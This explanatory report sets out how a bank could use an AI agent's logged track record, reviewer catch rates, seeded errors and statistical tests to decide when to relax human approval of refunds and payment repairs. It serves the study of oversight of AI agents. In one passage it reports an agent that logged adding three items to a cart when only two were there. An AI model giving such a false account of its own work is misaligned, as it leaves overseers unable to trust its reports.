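That interpretation is plausible, but the study measured how often people intervened, not how many errors they caught. People who reach 750 sessions were presumably happy with the agent, and nearly all of them were writing software. A bank's reviewers can't switch approval off as those users could, but they can get much the same effect by approving actions faster, which would make an approval from the sixth month weaker evidence than one from the first. The bank should therefore record who approved each action, when, and how long they took.

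### What each log entry needs

The agent's track record is the set of logged actions by one version of the agent in one action class, each with a verdict on whether the action was right. The bank needs more than a list of approvals to reach that verdict and to revise it later.

| Field | What to record | What the bank uses it for |
|---|---|---|
| Agent version | Model, instructions, tools and permissions | Knowing which agent the record describes |
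| Action class | Refund up to $500, or payment repair | Keeping the two records apart |
| Proposal | The exact action, the documents the agent used and the steps it took | Judging the case again later |
| Review | Who reviewed it, when, for how long, and which documents they opened | Deciding how much an approval is worth |
| Edit or rejection | Old and new values, and the reason | Separating errors from matters of taste |
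| Execution | What the bank's own systems did | Checking the agent's account of its work |
| Later outcome | Disputes, returned payments and complaints, with dates | Finding errors that the reviewer missed |
| Verdict | Wrong, no error found, or still open | Counting |

The log should include the agent's steps because the final output can look fine even when the work behind it was bad. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch an agent's errors by reviewing outputs alone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds that reviewing an agent afterwards requires a record of its actions rather than its predictions. For example, "Refund recommended, 94% confident" is a prediction. If the agent opened the customer's claim but never opened the merchant's reply, the log should show that too.

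Execution needs its own field because an agent's description of what it did may be false. In an experiment reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), one participant had an agent order food online. The agent logged that it had added three items to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. For a refund, the bank should take the amount and the account from its payment system, not from the agent's summary.

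Recording which documents the reviewer opened helps show whether they could have caught an error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gave an AI reviewer drafts with deliberate errors in figures from company accounts, and limited how many lines of the accounts it could look up. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An experiment on an AI reviewer is not evidence about people, but a person who approves a refund without opening the transaction history likewise has nothing to check it against.

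IMDA adds that nobody should be able to delete failures from a log. It describes how Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, keeps a tamper-proof record of every step its payroll agent takes, including actions its controls blocked. A bank should also record blocked actions. If the hard limit stops the refund agent from paying out $5,000, the customer's account is unaffected, but the agent still made a wrong decision.

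### Which edits count as errors

Reviewers often approve a proposal after changing it, so the bank has to decide how to count edited proposals. Hospital experience suggests that counting them all as successes would badly overstate the agent's reliability. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, a study of 919 messages, clinicians started from the AI's draft 58% of the time, but they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43% of those cases. A system that logged "draft used" would have counted many drafts as successes even though the clinician had discarded nearly all of the text.

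The size of a reviewer's edit doesn't show how serious the error was. Studies of AI drafts commonly use edit distance, which measures how much of the text someone changed, according to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*. That is reasonable for letters, but in a payment instruction, correcting an account number may change only one digit and keep the money from going to a stranger. A reviewer might also rewrite a whole explanatory note just because it sounded cold.

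A better rule is to count an edit as correcting an error if the unedited action would have paid the wrong party or the wrong amount, decided the claim the wrong way, or broken one of the bank's rules. Changes to wording or layout don't count. A $180 refund that should have been $175 is an error, and the log records the $5 difference so that the bank can later distinguish small errors from large ones. The bank should write the rule down before anyone starts counting, for the same reason that it fixes its error threshold in advance.

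Rejections need checking too, because a reviewer may reject a refund when the agent made no mistake. The customer may have just withdrawn the claim, or the reviewer may have misread the policy. Since rejections are rare, a second person can look at every one and check whether the proposal was wrong.

### How long to wait for late outcomes

Some errors appear only after the action takes effect, when a customer complains, a merchant disputes a refund or another bank returns a payment. The bank should not count an approved action as correct until there has been time for this to happen. Otherwise the newest part of the record will look the cleanest. Suppose half of all complaints about refunds arrive within 30 days. If last month's refunds have drawn two complaints in that time, about two more will probably follow.

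The bank can set the waiting time by checking how long errors took to surface in refunds it handled before it had an agent. A wait that covers 95% of those errors is long enough for most purposes. Without such data, 90 days is a sensible start for refunds, because it gives the customer three monthly statements in which to notice a mistake. Misrouted corporate payments will probably surface sooner, since a supplier is waiting for the money. But a payment booked under the wrong reference could go unnoticed until the client reconciles its accounts at the end of the quarter, so 90 days is reasonable for corporate payments too. These figures are judgements, not industry standards.

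Even after the wait, the absence of a complaint is weak evidence that an action was right. Overpaid customers have no reason to complain, and those who get too little may not realise it. *Credit where credit is due* (2025), a research note from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), tested whether people could spot errors in credit decisions made with an algorithm's help. Some errors came from wrong data about the applicant and others from flawed logic. How well people did depended on how the lender explained the decision. Listing the data used made wrong data harder to spot but helped people challenge flawed logic, according to *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, a summary from AFIA, an Australian finance industry body. If people can miss a mistake in their own credit file while looking for one, a customer who has no reason to look will miss more. The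 log therefore records "no error found" rather than "right".

### Separate records for refunds and payment repairs

If the bank put refunds and payment repairs in one record, refunds would make up 99% of it. The agent could then get one repair in ten wrong, or 20 a month at an average loss of $50,000 each, and those errors would add only a tenth of a percentage point to the combined error rate.

The catch rate also differs between kinds of work. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants caught the hidden defect 75% of the time in one programming task and 8% of the time in another. Reviewers who are good at spotting an undeserved refund may be poor at spotting a wrong country code, so the bank can't measure the catch rate on refunds and apply it to repairs. The record may also contain few hard cases, even within one kind of work.

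### Measuring the catch rate

*VITAL* (2026), a framework for testing AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs validation. A bank can do this most directly by placing seeded errors, which are deliberately wrong proposals, in the review queue. The share that reviewers stop estimates the catch rate. The test with 1,053 coders used this method safely, because approving the dangerous command never ran anything. A bank would mark each seed in its systems, invisibly to the reviewer, so that an approved seed is not carried out. It would also leave the seeds out of the agent's record.

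The seeded errors have to be about as hard to spot as the agent's real mistakes. A $499 refund on a $12 purchase would only test whether reviewers are paying attention at all. The bank can make better seeds by taking mistakes the agent has made and changing the names and amounts. These should include things the agent overlooked as well as things it got wrong. The bank should spread the seeds across reviewers and the working day, since the coders did worst late in a session.

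Seeding also changes the catch rate it measures. Epping and colleagues ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images, where labellers got feedback on some images with known answers. When half of those known images showed cancerous cells, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the other images too, though they also raised more false alarms. Seeding will therefore probably make a bank's reviewers more alert, which is welcome, but the measured catch rate may apply only while the bank keeps seeding. The bank shouldn't assume that reviewers were equally careful with the approvals they gave before seeding began.

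A bank can use blind second review to estimate how many errors a reviewer catches in real proposals. A second person judges the same proposals without knowing what the first decided. If the first reviewer stopped seven out of ten of the errors the second person found, the first reviewer's catch rate is about 70%.

Anthropic's figures allow a test of this method. Its automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers had refused 137 of those 937. Using the check as a second reviewer would have given an estimated human catch rate of 14.6%, close to the true rate of 13.6%. But the check is software, whereas two people tend to miss the same things. An error that both miss is left out of the calculation, which makes the first reviewer look better than they are. In the blood-cell experiment, people's misses overlapped so much that when only 10% of the cells were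 cancerous, a majority vote of seven people missed more of them than a typical individual did.

A bank could reduce that overlap by using an AI as the second reviewer, though the AI would have its own blind spots. The physicians in the message study missed omissions about as often as other errors, but *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* finds that AI judges are worse at noticing omissions than other errors.

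Shadow running prevents the agent's suggestion from influencing the employee. The agent decides on live cases, but the bank records its decisions without acting on them. An employee handles each case from scratch without seeing what the agent chose, and another person settles any disagreement. This measures the agent's error rate without relying on approvals. It costs more than review because the employee does the whole job, and it can't show how a customer would have reacted to the agent's decision. It also misses errors when the employee and agent make the same mistake.

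A bank can also use shadow running to measure the catch rate. Each wrong decision it uncovers is a real agent error, which the bank can later show to a reviewer who hasn't seen the case. But a good agent makes few errors. If about 3 decisions in 1,000 are wrong, it takes roughly 7,000 shadow cases to collect 20 errors, so most banks will have to write some of their seeded errors themselves.

A bank that redesigns its approval screen still needs to measure its reviewers' accuracy, because it could easily mistake faster reviews for better ones. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed a new display for people checking an agent's work and tested it with 12 of them. The participants found errors faster, but their accuracy hardly improved, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right.

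### Six rejections in 3,000 refunds

Suppose the example bank logs 3,000 refund proposals from one version of its agent over four or five days. Reviewers reject six, and a second person confirms that all six were wrong. Over the same days, the bank adds 20 seeded errors to the queue, and the reviewers catch 14.

The catch rate is 14 out of 20, or 70%. If reviewers stop 70% of wrong proposals, the six they stopped came from a total of about 8.6 (6 ÷ 0.7). Reviewers therefore probably approved two or three wrong refunds. The agent's error rate is nearer 0.29% than the 0.20% calculated from rejections alone.

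Twenty seeds is a small sample, so with 14 caught, the true catch rate could be from about 46% to 88% at 95% confidence. That puts the number of real errors between roughly 7 and 13. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the catch rate. Its last row uses the figure from the test with coders as a warning, not as an estimate for bank staff.

| Catch rate | Real errors implied by six rejections | Error rate | Actions needed for a zero-rejection record, compared with perfect review |
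|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6 | 0.20% | 1.0 times |
| 88% | 7 | 0.23% | 1.1 times |
| 70% | 8.6 | 0.29% | 1.4 times |
| 46% | 13 | 0.43% | 2.2 times |
| 13.6% | 44 | 1.5% | 7.4 times |

The range of 7 to 13 covers only the uncertainty from the small number of seeds. It treats the six rejections as fixed, although another 3,000 proposals might have produced four or nine, and it assumes that the seeds were as hard to spot as the real errors. The bank can check that assumption against later outcomes. If complaints and disputes over the next 90 days reveal five wrong refunds that reviewers had approved, the bank knows of 11 errors, of which reviewers stopped six. Reviewers therefore caught at most 55% of the real errors, and the seeds were probably too easy.

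At $4 a review, 20 seeds cost $80 of reviewers' time and 100 seeds would cost $400. If reviewers caught 70 of the 100, the range for real errors would shrink to between about 8 and 10. A blind second review of all the approved refunds would cost about $12,000. A second review of only 300 would be cheaper, but it would have less than a one-in-four chance of including any of the missed errors.

If reviewers reject nothing, dividing by 0.7 can't correct for the errors they miss, because the result is still zero. The bank can discount the length of the record instead. Reviewers have only a 70% chance of rejecting each wrong proposal, so the bank needs 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4, times as many actions to learn as much as it would from perfect reviewers. A run of 3,000 refunds with no rejections provides about as much evidence as 2,100 with no rejections from perfect reviewers.

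## How many clean actions justify loosening

Whether the equivalent of 2,100 clean refunds is enough depends on the bank's tolerable error rate, the highest share of wrong actions it accepts in an action class that runs without human approval. A long record can show, at a stated confidence, that an agent's error rate is below that figure, though no record can show that the agent never makes mistakes. The bank has to choose the tolerable rate first because it determines how many clean actions are needed.

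### Choosing the tolerable error rate

Factories face a similar choice about inspecting parts. Baudin (2017) describes a rule from the statistician W. Edwards Deming, which divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. Inspecting every part saves money only if the share of defective parts is above that ratio. For refunds, with a $4 review and a $250 loss, the threshold is 1.6%.

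Deming's rule leaves out the errors that inspectors miss. On average, one review saves the bank the error rate times the catch rate times the loss per wrong action, and it pays for itself when that exceeds its cost. At a catch rate of 70%, the break-even error rates are:

- refunds (class A): 4 ÷ (0.7 × 250) = 2.3%
- payment repairs (class B): 40 ÷ (0.7 × 50,000) = 0.11%

The second figure is provisional, because the bank has measured its catch rate only on refunds.

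The break-even error rate rises as reviewers catch fewer errors. If they caught only 13.6%, like the coders in Anthropic's test, reviewing refunds would break even only if the agent got about 12% of them wrong. A bank that neglected review could therefore use its reviewers' low catch rate to justify dropping review. To avoid this, the bank should calculate the break-even rate using the catch rate its reviewers could reach with reasonable effort.

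The bank has good reasons to set a stricter limit than break-even. At 2.3%, the agent would get about 460 refunds wrong every month. The $250 average counts only the bank's own loss, but a customer whose valid claim the agent refuses also loses money, and a supervisor may not care that the bank came out ahead. The loss figures are estimates, and if each wrong repair actually costs $100,000, the break-even rate for repairs halves. Once review ends, the bank will also be slower to notice if the agent gets worse, so it needs some margin.

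The invented bank sets the error-rate limit at 0.1% for both classes. The table shows what dropping review would save in a year if the agent's error rate were exactly at that limit.

| | Refunds | Payment repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviewing every action | $960,000 | $96,000 |
| Losses that review would prevent | $42,000 | $84,000 |
| Net saving from dropping review | $918,000 | $12,000 |

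For repairs, the 0.1% limit is barely under break-even, so the bank would gain almost nothing by loosening approval for an agent that only just meets it. For refunds, the limit is very strict. The agent with six rejections in 3,000 refunds fails because its estimated error rate is 0.29%, yet at that rate reviewers cost $80,000 a month and prevent about $10,000 of losses. A bank that decides this isn't worth the money can reasonably set a looser limit for the next record, but not for the one it has already counted.

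### The zero-error formula

If an agent gets a share p of its actions wrong and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets n actions in a row right is (1 − p)^n. An agent with an error rate of 0.1% would complete 1,000 actions without an error 37% of the time, so a clean record of 1,000 actions is weak evidence that an agent's error rate is below 0.1%.

The bank wants a record long enough that an agent at the limit would produce it only 5% of the time. It sets (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solves for n:

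n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, n comes to 2,994.2, so the bank needs 2,995 clean actions.

The same equation, solved for p, gives the upper bound: the highest error rate still compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. After 20 clean trials the upper bound is 13.9%, and after 50 it is 5.8%, according to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world. Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, applied the formula to the common practice of trusting an AI agent after ten clean approvals. Ten approvals leave an upper bound of 25.9%, so they can't distinguish an agent that never fails from one that fails a quarter of the time. (Both work at Pheo, which makes software for controlling agents, but anyone can check the arithmetic.)

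The rule of three simplifies this calculation. Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is about −p when p is small, n is roughly 3 ÷ p and the upper bound is roughly 3 ÷ n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. A surgeon with 100 uneventful operations can rule out, with 95% confidence, a complication rate above about 3%. The approximation works for more than about 30 cases.

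The 95% means that an agent at or above 0.1% would pass the test at most one time in 20, not that an agent with 2,995 clean actions has a 95% chance of being below 0.1%. If the bank tests many action classes separately, the chance of wrongly loosening at least one grows. With 20 classes, all exactly at the limit, it should expect to loosen one wrongly. Taneja and Weber point out that a bank can avoid this by requiring higher confidence in each class.

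They also warn that limiting the error rate per action doesn't limit the total number of errors. At an error rate of 0.1%, the bank should expect 20 wrong refunds a month. It would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong repair in a month, and a 91% chance over a year.

How the bank chooses which actions to count also matters. *Sampling Methodologies*, a handbook for examiners at the OCC, the US bank supervisor, allows conclusions about a whole population only from items selected at random. A sample picked by judgment can inform examiners' views, but it can't support an estimate of the exception rate. For the bank, this means counting either every action in a period or a random sample of them. It can't reach 2,995 clean refunds by choosing the ones whose paperwork was easiest to check.

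Some published promotion rules are not based on such a calculation. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a rule under which an agent gains autonomy in a skill when a person authorises it and the agent's correction rate is both below a threshold and lower than it was three batches of work earlier. The rule sets no minimum batch size. With batches of 100 and a threshold of 1%, an agent that is wrong 3% of the time would meet the threshold in about one batch in five. The second condition also means that an agent that never needed a correction could not be promoted, because its correction rate could not fall.

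### Allowing for a few errors

In class A, the agent handles 2,995 refunds in four or five days, but the bank then has to wait 90 days for late complaints. In class B, 2,995 repairs take 15 months. If reviewers catch only 70% of errors, accumulating enough actions takes about 1.4 times as long in both classes.

Good agents will also often fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05%, half the limit, has a 78% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 actions. Even an agent with a rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the limit, would fail about a quarter of the time.

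The remedy is a longer test that allows a few errors. As before, the bank sets the length so that an agent whose error rate is at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing.

| Errors allowed | Actions needed | Time for refunds | Time for repairs | Chance that an agent at 0.05% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 4–5 days | 15 months | 22% |
| 1 | 4,740 | 7 days | 2 years | 31% |
| 2 | 6,290 | 9–10 days | 2 years 7 months | 39% |
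| 10 | 16,960 | 25 days | 7 years | 77% |

For refunds, the last row is clearly the best choice. The bank spends three more weeks collecting cases, and a good agent's chance of passing rises from 22% to 77%. No row is attractive for repairs, because the bank would replace the agent several times before it could complete 16,960 of them.

The bank has to choose a row before it starts. If it began with the first row and moved down one each time the agent made an error, a bad agent would get several chances to pass. An agent exactly at the limit would pass one of the first three rows 9.4% of the time, almost double the 5% the bank intended.

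### Restarting the count

A simpler rule is to restart the count from zero after every error and wait for 2,995 clean actions in a row. This rule is lenient, even though the agent loses all credit for its earlier work, because its earlier errors no longer count either.

Suppose the refund agent's true error rate is 0.2%, twice the limit. It would pass a single test of 2,995 refunds about once in 400 attempts. But at 20,000 refunds a month it makes about 40 errors, and if the test restarts after each one, it gets about 40 attempts a month. Its chance of passing is then about 10% in any month and about 70% over a year. If it passed, the bank would loosen approval for an agent that makes twice as many errors as the limit allows.

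Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, encountered this problem in assessing software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The software had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, and the plan was to test it on about 5,000 simulated demands without a failure. (The number is higher than the bank's because the plan called for 99% confidence.) If the software failed, engineers would fix the fault. One proposal was then to repeat the same test on the repaired software, on the grounds that this gave no credit for earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright objected that an early failure is evidence against the software's reliability, and that software retested often enough will eventually pass.

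They calculate that a failure on the 1,000th demand should require 5,635 further clean demands, about 1,000 more than the original test. A failure at the end of the test should require only 2,033, because the long clean run before it is still evidence of reliability. Restarting the test from zero is therefore too lenient after the early failure and too strict after the late one.

Taneja and Weber's own design restarts the count after each rejection, which they treat only as a burden on the user. For an action class with a 2% limit, they calculate that an agent needs 149 clean approvals in a row, and that getting there takes 965 approvals on average. That average is for an agent whose error rate is exactly 2%, so an agent right at the limit will always pass eventually. At the bank, an agent right at the 0.1% limit would pass after 19,000 refunds on average, which is less than a month's work.

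### Sequential tests

A sequential test solves this by letting the bank check the record after every action, for as long as it likes, while keeping the risk of a wrong pass at 5%. The statistician Abraham Wald published the classic version in 1945. With newer "anytime-valid" tests, the limit on that risk holds no matter why the bank stops checking.

The bank can test the agent's track record with an imaginary bet. It starts with $1 and bets against the claim that the agent's error rate is 0.1% or higher. Each correct action multiplies the money by 1.0005, and each wrong action halves it. If the claim is true, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance of it ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. If it does reach $20, the bank can therefore reject the claim and loosen approval.

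With these stakes, an agent that makes no errors passes after about 5,990 actions, and each error adds about 1,390 more. An agent with a true error rate of 0.05% eventually passes, after an average of about 20,000 actions, which is one month of refunds. An agent with a 0.2% error rate had a 70% chance of passing within a year when the count restarted, but now has less than one chance in 10,000 of ever passing.

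The bank can raise the stakes to finish sooner. If each clean action multiplies the pot by 1.001, a clean record passes after about 3,000 actions, almost as fast as the zero-error test. But one error wipes out 99.9% of the pot, and the agent needs about 6,900 more clean actions to win it back. The bank has to fix the stakes in advance or average over several, as *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does.

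Li and colleagues use the method to estimate how likely the next case is to fail in a way nobody has seen yet. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents and sorted the failures into 538 kinds. It took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Refund decisions are more alike than coding sessions, so a bank would probably need fewer cases. Still, a record long enough to measure the overall error rate can leave many possible errors unseen.

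The method also works when an AI does most of the checking and people audit only some of its verdicts. This reduced the human verdicts needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. A bank would probably accept that tradeoff for 20,000 refunds a month, but with 200 repairs a month it would be short of sessions.

### Similar cases count for less

All the calculations so far, except the last kind of test, treat each action as a separate trial, but a bank's cases often come in groups. A client's accounting system may leave the same field blank in ten payments, or ten customers may dispute the same charge from one merchant. If the agent handles the first one correctly, it will probably do the same with the other nine, so they add little to what the bank knows.

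Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the group size and r is the correlation between cases in the same group, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they always turn out the same way. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7. The 2,995 clean actions are then equivalent to about 810 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.1% to 0.37%. To get back to 0.1%, the bank would need about 11,080 clean actions, which would take 17 days for refunds or more than four and a half years for repairs.

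This adjustment is only approximate when the record contains no errors, and the bank can't estimate how correlated errors are from such a record. A cautious bank can instead count each group once, so that ten repairs with the same missing field for the same client count as one. If every case came in a group of ten, 2,995 actions would count as about 300. That is probably too strict for refunds, but the bank has more refund cases than it needs, so the stricter count does little harm.

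*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even the slightest correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a growing run of successes can eventually lower an assessor's confidence if the assessor starts with weak evidence and allows for correlation in the most pessimistic way. This happens because the run could also come from a system that is not quite good enough and whose tests tend to succeed together.

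Sequential tests help, but less than they first appear to. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which applies them to AI agents, stresses that anytime-valid tests don't assume independence. But the guarantee covers only an agent whose chance of error is at least 0.1% on every action, given everything that came before. It doesn't cover an agent whose errors come in bursts. That agent's chance of error is low between bursts, so it could pass during a quiet spell and still be wrong on more than 0.1% of its actions over a year.

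### Rare disasters

The error rate also counts a $5 overpayment to a customer the same as a client's payroll sent to a stranger. If one repair in 100,000 went disastrously wrong, the agent would have a 97% chance of completing 2,995 repairs without a disaster. By the rule of three, the bank would need about 300,000 clean repairs to rule out disasters at that rate, which would take 125 years at 200 a month.

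The bank has to account for such an event even though it is rare. If the disaster cost $10 million, it would add $100 to the expected cost of every unreviewed repair, on top of the ordinary losses, while a review costs $40. This risk alone could therefore make review worth paying for, yet the agent's record would contain almost no information about it.

Engineers of aircraft and reactors ran into the same limit decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They concluded that nobody could confirm such a figure before a very long period of use, and that better statistics would not help because there was too little evidence. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites a similar caution in IEC 61508, an international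 standard for safety-related electronic systems, that testing can hardly ever demonstrate reliability that high.

Fixing each error as it appears doesn't remove the difficulty, because frequent faults show up first and the rare ones remain. In one command-and-control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures less than quadrupled. They also cite data on large programs in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Those programs were conventional software, and an agent built on a language model may fail in other patterns, but assuming that it has fewer rare faults would be optimistic.

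Their solution is to avoid depending on extreme reliability. Guidelines for the British nuclear industry at the time did not let anyone assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked, so plants needed separate safety mechanisms as well. The bank's $500 cap on refunds rules out a $10 million mistake, so the bank doesn't need 300,000 clean refunds to exclude one. Payment repairs have no equivalent cap. Until the bank adds one, or some other independent check, the length of the agent's record isn't enough to decide whether to end human approval for them.

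### Starting from a prior belief

The methods above use only the agent's record. A Bayesian calculation also uses a prior, which is how likely the bank thought each possible error rate was before seeing the record. Each recorded action then changes those probabilities. The result is the kind of statement most managers want, such as "there is a 95% probability that the agent's error rate is below 0.1%".

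For error rates the usual choice is a Beta prior, which has two numbers, a and b, that work roughly like counts of imaginary wrong and right actions. As the agent completes real actions, the bank adds the wrong ones to a and the right ones to b. A prior with a = 1 and b = 1 treats every error rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With that prior the bank needs 2,994 clean actions to be 95% sure that the error rate is below 0.1%, one fewer than the zero-error formula requires. Littlewood and Wright show that the two approaches always differ by one action in this case.

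Other priors give very different answers.

| Prior (a, b) | Belief before the record | Clean actions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | No information, on another common definition | About 1,920 |
| 1, 1 | Every error rate equally likely | 2,994 |
| 1, 1,000 | Average error rate about 0.1% | 1,995 |
| 2, 398 | Average error rate 0.5% | About 4,340 |

The first two rows both use standard priors for claiming to know nothing, yet they differ by more than 1,000 actions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* makes the general point that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting advice when a record contains no events. It recommends that people put what they really know into the prior and be candid about it. This is sensible for a bank that has relevant evidence, such as a few hundred cases of shadow running, but risky for one that wants a particular answer,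 since the third row would shorten the wait for repairs from 15 months to 10 based on an opinion.

Littlewood and Strigini prefer the Bayesian approach and use it to show how little a clean record proves by itself. For an observer with no useful prior knowledge, a system that has run for some time without failing has a 50:50 chance of running that long again. An agent with 2,995 clean refunds therefore has an even chance of making an error in the next 2,995, which is less than five days' work. This is compatible with the 0.1% limit, which allows about three errors in that many refunds. In another example, software runs for 1,000 hours without failing. An observer can conclude from this that it will probably run for a million hours only if they believed almost as much before the test started.

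Bayesian methods also let the bank set its requirement as a forecast. Littlewood and Wright favour this because users care about how a system will perform, not about a bound on its failure rate. For repairs, the bank might want to be 95% sure that next month's 200 will all be right. With a = 1 and b = 1, that takes about 3,800 clean repairs. If the agent makes one error along the way, the total doubles to about 7,700, whereas one error adds only 58% to the total for the 0.1% limit. A forecast is a better target where a single error does serious harm. It is unsuitable for refunds, because no realistic agent will get 20,000 right every month.

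Conservative Bayesian inference is meant for people who can't justify a full prior. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as a 50% chance that the agent's error rate is 0.05% or less. As *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) explains, the assessor then takes the worst result from all the priors that fit that statement. Here the worst prior splits the probability evenly between a rate of 0.05% and a rate just above 0.1%. These rates are hard to tell apart, so the bank would need about 5,890 clean actions to be 95% sure of meeting its limit, nearly twice as many as with the zero-error formula. If it could defend a 90% chance instead of 50% in the initial statement, it would need only about 1,490.

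*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have used these methods on self-driving cars, partly to identify levels of reliability that road testing can't feasibly demonstrate. A bank benefits because someone has to write down the belief that allows a shorter test, so a risk committee can challenge it.

For refunds, the choice of method matters little, because one month supplies more cases than any of these priors requires. For repairs, raising the initial belief from 50% to 90% cuts the clean work required from two and a half years to seven and a half months. The bank would be loosening approval largely because of its initial belief, which would need very strong support when each error costs $50,000.

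## Checking whether the record reflects only easy cases

Every calculation so far assumes that the agent's future cases will resemble those in its record. Sceptics can doubt this even if they accept that every recorded action was right and that the bank did its sums correctly. An error rate is an average over the case mix, the proportions of easy, hard and hostile cases. If nearly all the agent's recorded cases were easy, another 10,000 like them would only make the estimate of its error rate on easy cases more precise. If the bank then drops approval, nobody will be checking the agent's actions when harder cases arrive.

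*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) warns that routine tasks may miss failures that a wider range of situations would expose. Mike Hsu used to run the OCC, which regulates national banks, as Acting Comptroller of the Currency. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent which gets 90% of tasks right and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable once it works alone. ABA Banking Journal (2025) warns of a "737 Max moment" for finance, after the airliner whose automated controls contributed to two fatal crashes. This is an analogy rather than evidence, but it fits because the aircraft had carried passengers for more than a year before the first crash.

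### What 3,000 clean refunds leave open

Suppose the invented bank has 3,000 error-free refunds, just enough to meet its 0.1% limit, but only 100 of them were hard, for instance because the customer and the merchant contradicted each other. The zero-error formula gives an upper bound on the error rate of about 3% for the hard refunds and about 0.1% for the rest.

| | Routine refunds | Hard refunds |
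|---|---|---|
| Clean actions in the record | 2,900 | 100 |
| Upper bound on the error rate | 0.10% | 2.95% |
| Share of the work after approval ends | 80% | 20% |
| Bound multiplied by share | 0.08% | 0.59% |

If hard cases rise to 20% of the work, the weighted bounds add up to about 0.67%. That could mean 135 wrong refunds a month, and the limit is 20.

Adding the bounds is a little too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst about both groups at once. If both error rates were that high, the agent would have had only a 1 in 400 chance of a clean record. If we consider only combinations of error rates that would produce a clean record at least 5% of the time, the total falls to 0.59%, which is still almost six times the limit.

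The agent may be excellent at hard refunds, but the bank can't tell from 100 completed without an error. An agent that got 1% of hard refunds wrong would still have a 37% chance of achieving that record.

For refunds, the money at stake is modest. Review breaks even at an error rate of 2.3%, so the bank would save money by ending it even at 0.67%, though doing so would break the bank's own limit. For payment repairs, however, an error rate of 0.67% would cost about $67,000 a month, compared with $8,000 for reviewing every repair.

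### Hard cases that went to a person

Agents often hand difficult cases to staff, so those cases never enter the agents' records. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes are observed. Lending is the usual example. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains that a lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan. A lender with a low default rate may therefore know very little about whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

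The effect on the case mix can be large. Suppose the agent passed 625 hard disputes to staff while building its record of 3,000, and the bank later let it decide such disputes too. Hard cases would then make up 725 of every 3,625, or 20%, as shown in the table.

The standard correction gives extra weight to recorded cases that resemble the missing ones. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, warn that such methods often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker knew. If the agent hands over every dispute with contradictory evidence, for example, the bank has no recorded cases of that kind to weight. Decision-makers may also see information that the data lack, as when a clerk takes a dispute away from the agent because the customer sounded coached on the phone. *Identification and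 Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers this problem.

Differences between supervisors can help a little. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) relies on decision-makers often receiving similar cases but treating them differently. If one supervisor leaves contradictory disputes to the agent and another never does, the bank can study how the agent handled the first supervisor's disputes. It still learns nothing about the disputes that every supervisor withholds.

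When a refund agent escalates a dispute, an employee decides it, so the bank has a decision to compare with the agent's. A lender has no such comparison for rejected applicants, because nobody finds out whether they would have repaid. The bank can have the agent decide the escalated disputes too, without acting on its decisions, and compare the answers. To do that, it has to log the cases the agent didn't finish. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that recording only executed actions creates survivorship bias, because abandoned proposals disappear before anyone counts outcomes.

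### A quiet month

The refund agent handles 3,000 cases in less than five days. Those days might not include an airline bankruptcy, a data outage, the Christmas rush or a wave of fraud. If so, more refunds from the same period wouldn't show how the agent handles such events.

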